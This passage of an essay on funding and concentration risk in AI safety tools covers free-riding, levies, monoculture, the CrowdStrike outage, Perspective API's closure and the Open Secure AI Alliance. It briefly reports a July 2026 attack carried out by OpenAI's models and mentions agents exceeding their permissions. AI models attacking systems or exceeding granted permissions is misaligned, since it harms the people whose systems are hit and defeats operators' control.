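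More funders make the gap wider. Ten such funders would give about $2.7 million in total, or about $270,000 each, when $15 million would be best for the group. A long list of donors can therefore be a poor guide to how well they are funding a tool.

Public money may not help as much as one would expect. Suppose a government adds $1 million to the two funders' pool.

| Where the public money comes from | Each funder's gift | Total in the fund |
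|---|---|---|
| No public money | $1 million | $2 million |
| $1 million, from a tax of $500,000 on each funder | $500,000 | $2 million |
| $1 million, from taxes on people who gave nothing | $667,000 | $2.33 million |
| $3 million, from a tax of $1.5 million on each funder | $0 | $3 million |

In the second row, the funders cut their gifts by the amount they pay in tax. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that this happens whenever the tax falls only on contributors and takes no more from each than it was already giving. Total supply rises if the tax also falls on people who gave nothing, or if it takes more from a contributor than that contributor gave. A small levy on companies that already fund safety tools could therefore leave total supply unchanged, while a large enough one would increase it.

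Real donors don't quite follow this theory, because many want credit for their own gift and paying a tax gives them none. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by the economist James Andreoni, forced contributions displaced voluntary giving at a rate of about 71%, rather than the 100% the theory predicts. In a later study of American charities, Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that the rate for government grants was about 75%, mostly because charities that received a grant did less fundraising.

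A large first gift could have the same effect. ROOST wrote after its first 100 days that its initial money let it concentrate on building the organisation instead of raising funds. That was a good use of its engineers' first months, but it also delayed working out who would pay later. Funders could reduce that risk by promising part of a grant only as a match for new donations.

### What happens when the money runs out

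OpenSSL was badly underfunded long before AI increased its workload. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of vulnerable servers. Websites around the world relied on OpenSSL, including those of some of the world's richest companies. Yet Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that supported it, said donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation also earned money from consulting, but the project had only one full-time developer.

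Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies responded to the Heartbleed bug by pledging $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. The speed of the response suggests they could easily have afforded to give earlier. Free-riding explains part of the neglect, but many companies probably didn't know how little anybody else was giving. A funder could inform them cheaply by publishing the income and staff numbers of every tool that many firms depend on.

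The catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) relied on one funder, the US government, which pays the nonprofit MITRE to run it. The catalogue gives each known software flaw a number, so that companies can be sure they are discussing the same problem. Security teams around the world used it but had little reason to pay for it while the US government did. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire on 16 April. The government's cybersecurity agency extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Within a day of the warning, some members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation that would seek a wider range of funders.

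IFTAS, a nonprofit that supported volunteer moderators on Mastodon and similar networks, got no such rescue. These networks consist of thousands of small, separately run servers, often with no paid staff. IFTAS ran a free service that checked images on these servers for child abuse material and another that helped the servers share blocklists. In early 2025, at about the time ROOST announced its $27 million, IFTAS shut down both services because it couldn't raise enough money.

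Donors didn't necessarily choose badly. ROOST's code can serve any number of users, while IFTAS's costs grew with use because it had to process every image itself. Free code also lasts better when money runs out. If ROOST closed, Kyodo could keep running its copy of Coop, although nobody would be paid to repair it. But the volunteers who relied on IFTAS were the people least able to install a tool on their own servers, so funders who pay only for code will miss many of the smallest users.

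### Grants, levies and membership dues

One-off gifts are good for starting a tool, but maintaining it requires funding every year. Government grants, compulsory levies and membership dues can all provide this.

| Source | Who pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | Taxpayers | Can support tools with no commercial sponsor | Depends on budgets and political priorities |
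| Levy | Every firm in an industry, by law | Firms can't free-ride | Needs legislation and a fair way to spend the money |
| Membership dues | Firms that choose to join | Can start quickly and renew each year | Members can leave, and the largest payers have the most influence |

Grants suit tools whose benefits are spread so widely that no company would pay for them. Governments can also build tools themselves and give them away, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its Inspect framework. The risk is that a government can cut a small programme for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, as the CVE scare shows. Funding from several governments would be safer, though each might wait for the others to pay.

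Dues are already common in open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that looks after software for AI agents, charges its eight top members $350,000 each a year if they already belong to the Linux Foundation, or $2.8 million in total. A company with fewer than 100 staff pays $10,000 if it is new to both organisations. That would be $2,000 per employee for the homework company, compared with $3.50 for a top member with 100,000 employees.

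The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the top members' benefits, including a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over strategy, the budget and new projects. These benefits give companies a reason to pay for tools they could otherwise use free, and limit free-riding better than an appeal to generosity. But a board of large companies may favour tools that suit large companies. A safety consortium could reserve free seats for small developers or for the people the tools protect, such as parents and teachers.

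A levy on AI providers' sales would solve the free-riding problem most directly. If those sales totaled $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year, more than a third of ROOST's initial funding. Providers would probably pass some of the levy on to deployers, but even if they passed on all of it, a deployer with a $20,000 bill for model access would pay $2 more.

Britain's gambling industry offers a precedent. For years, betting companies decided how much to give towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling addiction. In April 2025, the government replaced this system with a compulsory levy that it expected to raise about £100 million a year, more than the companies had been giving. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the voluntary money, then announced that it would close. As Bergstrom, Blume and Varian would predict, the levy displaced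 voluntary giving but was large enough to raise the total.

Britain's gambling levy could fund an existing network of clinics to treat a recognised problem. With a levy for AI safety tools, someone would have to decide which tools to fund, and officials may be no better than other buyers at judging quality. The government could instead let the companies that pay the levy choose among approved projects. Since they couldn't keep any of the money by giving less, they would have more reason to pick tools that work.

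## What goes wrong when many firms rely on one tool or supplier?

If a funder pays for one good guardrail instead of ten mediocre ones, every firm gets a better tool, but they all get the same faults. This creates a risk of correlated failure, where many firms fail at once because they use the same tool or supplier.

### When a better filter does more harm

Suppose 100 firms run separate filters, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one firm's filter fails each year. If all 100 firms switch to a shared filter with a 0.5% chance of failing, the average falls to 0.5 firms a year. But all 100 firms now lose their filter at the same time, about once every 200 years.

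Whether the switch reduces harm depends on how harm grows with N, the number of firms that fail.

| How harm grows | Expected harm, 100 separate filters | Expected harm, one shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| One failure does as much harm as 100 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| In proportion to N | 1 | 0.5 |
| With the square of N | 2 | 50 |

In the last row, the shared filter's expected harm is 0.5% × 100², or 50 units, which is 25 times that of the separate filters. It would match them only if it failed about once in 5,000 years.

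The top row fits a bully who needs only one chatbot to write cruel messages. A hundred separate filters give him 100 chances to find a weak one, so the shared filter is far safer. The middle row fits bad advice about eating, where the harm to one pupil doesn't depend on what other chatbots do. The last row fits failures that make each other worse. If every homework chatbot fails in the same week, schools can't switch to another, and the few engineers who understand the filter have 100 customers to help. The square is only an illustration, but it would be right if each failing firm made things worse for every other failing firm.

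Switching to the shared filter halves a firm's own risk, while the extra harm from firms failing together falls mostly on others, so each firm has little reason to consider that harm. Firms can therefore each make a sensible choice and still end up too dependent on one supplier.

### The monoculture debate

Security researchers were arguing about this trade-off long before AI guardrails existed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that nearly all personal computers had the same weaknesses because they ran Microsoft's software. It compared this software monoculture to a farm with a single crop. The report argued that a spare computer protects against a random fault, but protects against an attack only if it is a different kind of computer, without the flaw that disabled the first. The report's publisher, a trade association, had long criticised Microsoft's dominance,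 though it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

One of the seven later wrote *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), which found three flaws in the argument. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and other defences, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system locked down by experts is much safer than two maintained by non-experts. Finally, two systems provide very little diversity compared with hundreds of varieties of potato, and they give a second target to an attacker who needs only one way in.

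The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop on the plan. A standard setup chosen by experts would protect against attacks that exploit bad settings, which the participants believed were the most common kind, although they had no data to confirm it. But it would make attacks on flaws in the software more dangerous, because one attack would work on every computer. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to use software that randomly rearranges each computer's memory. An attack written for one copy will then often crash another instead of taking control of it.

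A free guardrail with good default settings has similar effects. The homework company might write a poor policy or forget to switch on a category, and a shared default would prevent those mistakes. But anyone who found a way past the default could use it on every chatbot with the same settings.

A shared tool can do harm even when it doesn't fail. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can use its own reviewer or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms may choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people if both used their own reviewers.

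Suppose, for example, that one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own reviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

| Each firm uses | Chance that somebody hires the excellent applicant |
|---|---|
| The shared algorithm | 85% |
| Its own reviewer | 88% |

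If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss her whenever it ranks her last, whereas if they use separate reviewers, the second firm often corrects the first firm's mistake. Yet each firm has a better chance of hiring her if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does.

A second, different filter can catch harmful messages that the first one misses, although filtering, unlike hiring, is not a contest for a limited number of people. In the tests by Faulkner and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49% of harmful messages. If a provider used it and a deployer added a different filter with the same miss rate, only 24% of harmful messages would get past both, provided their mistakes were independent. If the deployer also used gpt-oss-safeguard, 49% would still get through. With two filters trained on similar data, the share would probably be somewhere in between.

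Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against some criticisms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that several algorithms together contain more information than one equally good algorithm, but point out that everyone could share a package that combines them, if one is practical to build. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring.

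The defence is weaker for guardrails because they have no fixed number of places to fill. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone above a certain score, an applicant would have a better chance if the firms used separate algorithms. A guardrail works in much the same way, since it lets through every message it scores as safe enough. If a shared filter wrongly blocks a pupil's question about her own illness, she will get the same refusal from every chatbot that uses it.

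### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured case of correlated failure came from CrowdStrike's Falcon, security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Insurance Journal reported that the crashes grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and interrupted banking and healthcare. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) notes that less than 1% of all Windows machines crashed.

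CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update got through its tests:

1. In February, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule that could check 21 pieces of information. The code that ran the rules supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never needed to look for it.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value. Its checking program approved the rule because it also expected 21 pieces.
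4. Customers' computers looked for the missing piece in the wrong part of memory and crashed.

CrowdStrike did not send the rule to a small group of computers first. It has since introduced staged rollouts and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. In the example with 100 firms, suppose the shared filter fails only because of bad updates, and the supplier always tries an update on one firm before the rest. If the fault shows up there, N is 1 instead of 100, and expected harm under the square rule falls from 50 to 0.005. But staged rollouts also make customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

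Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage would directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of it. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. These figures are rough because Parametrix produced them within a week, and the company sells insurance against such outages.

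Hospitals provide more direct evidence. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Most affected services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. The researchers scanned hospital systems over the internet, so they could tell which services had stopped responding but not how many patients suffered as a result.

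An update that crashed fewer than 1% of Windows machines could disrupt a third of these hospitals because of who CrowdStrike's customers were. S&P Global cites an estimate that the company had 20% of the cybersecurity market and worked with half of the Fortune 500. Some of its customers were suppliers that many other companies depended on. The number of users a guardrail has would likewise be a poor measure of the damage its failure could do. One cloud platform that runs the guardrail for 10,000 deployers matters more than 1,000 deployers that each run their own copy.

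The homework company should also decide in advance what happens if its filter stops working. It can block every message until the filter works again, which shuts down the product, or let messages through unchecked. If 100 companies use the same hosted filter and all let messages through, anyone who notices an outage can misuse all their products at once.

### The closure of Perspective API

A supplier can also withdraw a tool on purpose. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 to score how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. It was free, covered 18 languages and answered in a tenth of a second. The New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 research papers that used or studied it.

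Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and that it won't directly help users move to another one.

Small forums are among those that have to find a replacement for Perspective. The forum software Discourse has a plug-in that uses Perspective to flag posts for moderators. In the plug-in's discussion thread, one forum operator reported having no other tool for detecting toxic posts. Others recommended a general language model, which can follow each forum's own rules.

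| Alternative | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, so users can run their own copy | Covers seven languages, and learned from Jigsaw's data |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free and needs no hardware | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights, with a policy that the user can supply | Users need hardware and must keep track of their own policies |
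| A general language model | Can apply a forum's own rules | Someone has to write and test the instructions, and usually pay for use |

Switching takes work even when the replacement is free. A forum that flagged posts above 0.85 on Perspective can't use the same cut-off elsewhere, because a score of 0.85 from another model means something different. Rereading 1,000 posts at 15 seconds each to find a new cut-off would take a moderator about four hours.

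Researchers have a bigger problem because they can't repeat old measurements. Jigsaw had already changed the model without telling every user. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can compare new tools with the old one, but researchers can't use the archive to score new text.

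Jigsaw could have handed the project to another organization, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data. They also point out that Jigsaw published much more about Perspective than its closed competitors do about their tools, so the long list of known faults does not show that Perspective was worse than those tools.

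### Who owns the tools?

Nobody publishes reliable market shares for AI safety tools, but dependence clearly varies by type of tool. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most common way to recognise known abuse images, and fewer than five products can detect new ones. Text guardrails are much less concentrated, since one comparison described earlier tested 18. But counting products can exaggerate diversity. Detoxify and Perspective have different owners but were trained on some of the same data, so both may make the same mistake when a forum uses one to check the other.

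Larger companies have also been buying the startups that make these tools.

| Buyer | Company | Announced | Free or open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Mainly a commercial product, which became part of Cisco AI Defense |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Open-source scanners, which users may keep and change |
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | June 2025 | An open-source scanner for AI agents' tools |
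| Anthropic (hired the team) | Humanloop | August 2025 | None; its hosted testing service closed in September 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | A free game, alongside a commercial guardrail |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | Mainly a commercial hosted service |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | An open-source testing tool that OpenAI said it would keep open |

Humanloop's customers had to move because a hosted service ends when its owner shuts it down. Users of the open-source tools can keep their copies whatever the new owner decides, but those copies become less useful as attackers learn new tricks. A promise made at the time of an acquisition also doesn't guarantee how many engineers will still be working on the tool in five years.

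OpenAI's recent acquisition of Promptfoo also creates a conflict of interest, because developers use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. OpenAI could favour its own models by choosing tests that they pass easily, or by training them on the tests before rivals see them. Because the code is open, anyone can read and run the tests and easily spot crude favouritism, but it is harder to notice when tests are missing.

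Bias can arise without any such intention, as it did with Perspective. Google used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and other researchers used it to score the finished models. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A model trained on data filtered this way may learn to avoid such sentences, and Perspective would then give it a good score for avoiding them. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of whatever it measures. Anthropic followed the same principle when it handed its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, although Petri still needs an AI model from a provider as its judge.

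The homework company can still use Promptfoo to compare this month's instructions with last month's on the same model, because OpenAI's ownership of the tool hardly matters there. Before choosing between OpenAI and a rival, the company should add some tests from a source that neither of them controls.

### Which safeguards help?

Most safeguards protect well against only some of the ways in which a shared tool can fail.

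| Safeguard | Faulty update | Attack that works on every copy | Supplier closes the tool | Owner favours itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Strong | None | None | None |
| Running your own copy | Strong, if you test updates first | None, and repairs may arrive late | Strong at first | Some |
| Open licence | Some | Some, since outsiders can find and repair flaws | Strong, if somebody maintains the code | Some |
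| Shared formats | Weak | Weak | Makes switching cheaper | Makes comparison easier |
| Second supplier | Strong | Strong, if it has different flaws | Strong | Strong |
| Neutral governance | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong |

A second supplier can protect against all four types of failure, but how much depends on the number and quality of suppliers. Suppose the 100 firms split equally between two shared filters, each with an independent 0.5% chance of failing. Under the square rule, expected harm falls from 50 to about 25. With ten such filters, it falls to about 5. Even if the second of two filters is worse than the first, expected harm stays below 50 as long as the second's chance of failing is less than about 1.5%.

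A small developer has little reason to pay for this diversity. The homework company could keep a second filter as a backup, but even a simple hosted filter cost $2,800 a year to install and maintain in the earlier example. Running both filters on every message would catch more harm, but the false-alarm rate could rise from 6% to about 12%. A cloud platform could provide diversity much more cheaply by making one filter the default for half its customers and a different filter the default for the rest.

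The backup also shouldn't be prone to the same failures as the main tool. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, closed AI tools refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes how Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Another closed model with similar filters might have refused too. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells chips to people who run open models, but the incident supports it.

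Shared formats make a backup more practical. If the homework company writes its safety policy in plain English and keeps 200 labelled test messages in a standard file, it can try a new guardrail in an afternoon, whereas it would have to start again if the policy existed only as settings in one supplier's control panel.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a recent attempt at neutral governance, which is supposed to stop one company from deciding a tool's future alone. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting software and AI agents. In *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Muncaster (2026) counted nearly 40 companies at the start, and NVIDIA's list has since grown to more than 100. Members' contributions include a file format that prevents model weights from carrying hidden programs, a way to verify an agent's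 identity, and an NVIDIA framework that makes agents easier to test and audit.

On 2 September, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* says NVIDIA stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the alliance. The Linux Foundation had been a partner since July, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* describes the move as formalising a role the foundation had begun to play.

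The Linux Foundation may be neutral between vendors, but it favors open models. In July, its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) urged policymakers to treat them as defensive assets. The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was staying out because open-weight models could be used as weapons, and that he called for mandatory safety testing of all models. OpenAI has not joined either, and Google was also absent at the launch.

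All three companies joined Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for repairing open-source software. Google and OpenAI also belong to the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) set up in June to write shared specifications for testing AI systems. The disagreement over open models is therefore a more likely obstacle than distrust of the Linux Foundation. It also divides the companies in the acquisitions table, because all five security vendors belong to the alliance and the two model developers do not.

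Muncaster quotes three critics from the security industry. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam wants the leading model developers to take part and the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its permissions. The alliance's incident exchange, SAFE, would collect reports of such failures but not decide who pays for them. Gene Moody of Action1 points out that anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove its safeguards, though this matters more for stopping attackers than for helping a firm protect its own product.

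John Strand of Black Hills Information Security suspects that many such initiatives aim to set industry standards before governments legislate. Early standards can help a regulator. Ofcom, for example, could point to a working list of intimate images. But a government might adopt a weak standard because it already exists and more than 100 companies support it.

Moving to a foundation also doesn't prove that the Open Secure AI Alliance has become independent of NVIDIA. The alliance invites companies, researchers and governments to join, but its home page doesn't name a board or explain how members vote. Who employs the engineers may matter even more. If NVIDIA employed eight of a tool's ten maintainers, it could stop most of the work by moving them to another project, whoever owned the tool's name. The alliance could make this risk visible by publishing how many maintainers each company pays.

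Even perfectly neutral governance would not stop a flaw in a shared tool from causing failures at many companies at once. It might make the problem worse, because companies will adopt a tool more readily if no competitor controls it, so a flaw could affect more products. The alliance could reduce that risk by agreeing on common formats for safety policies and test results, then supporting at least two independently written tools that use them.
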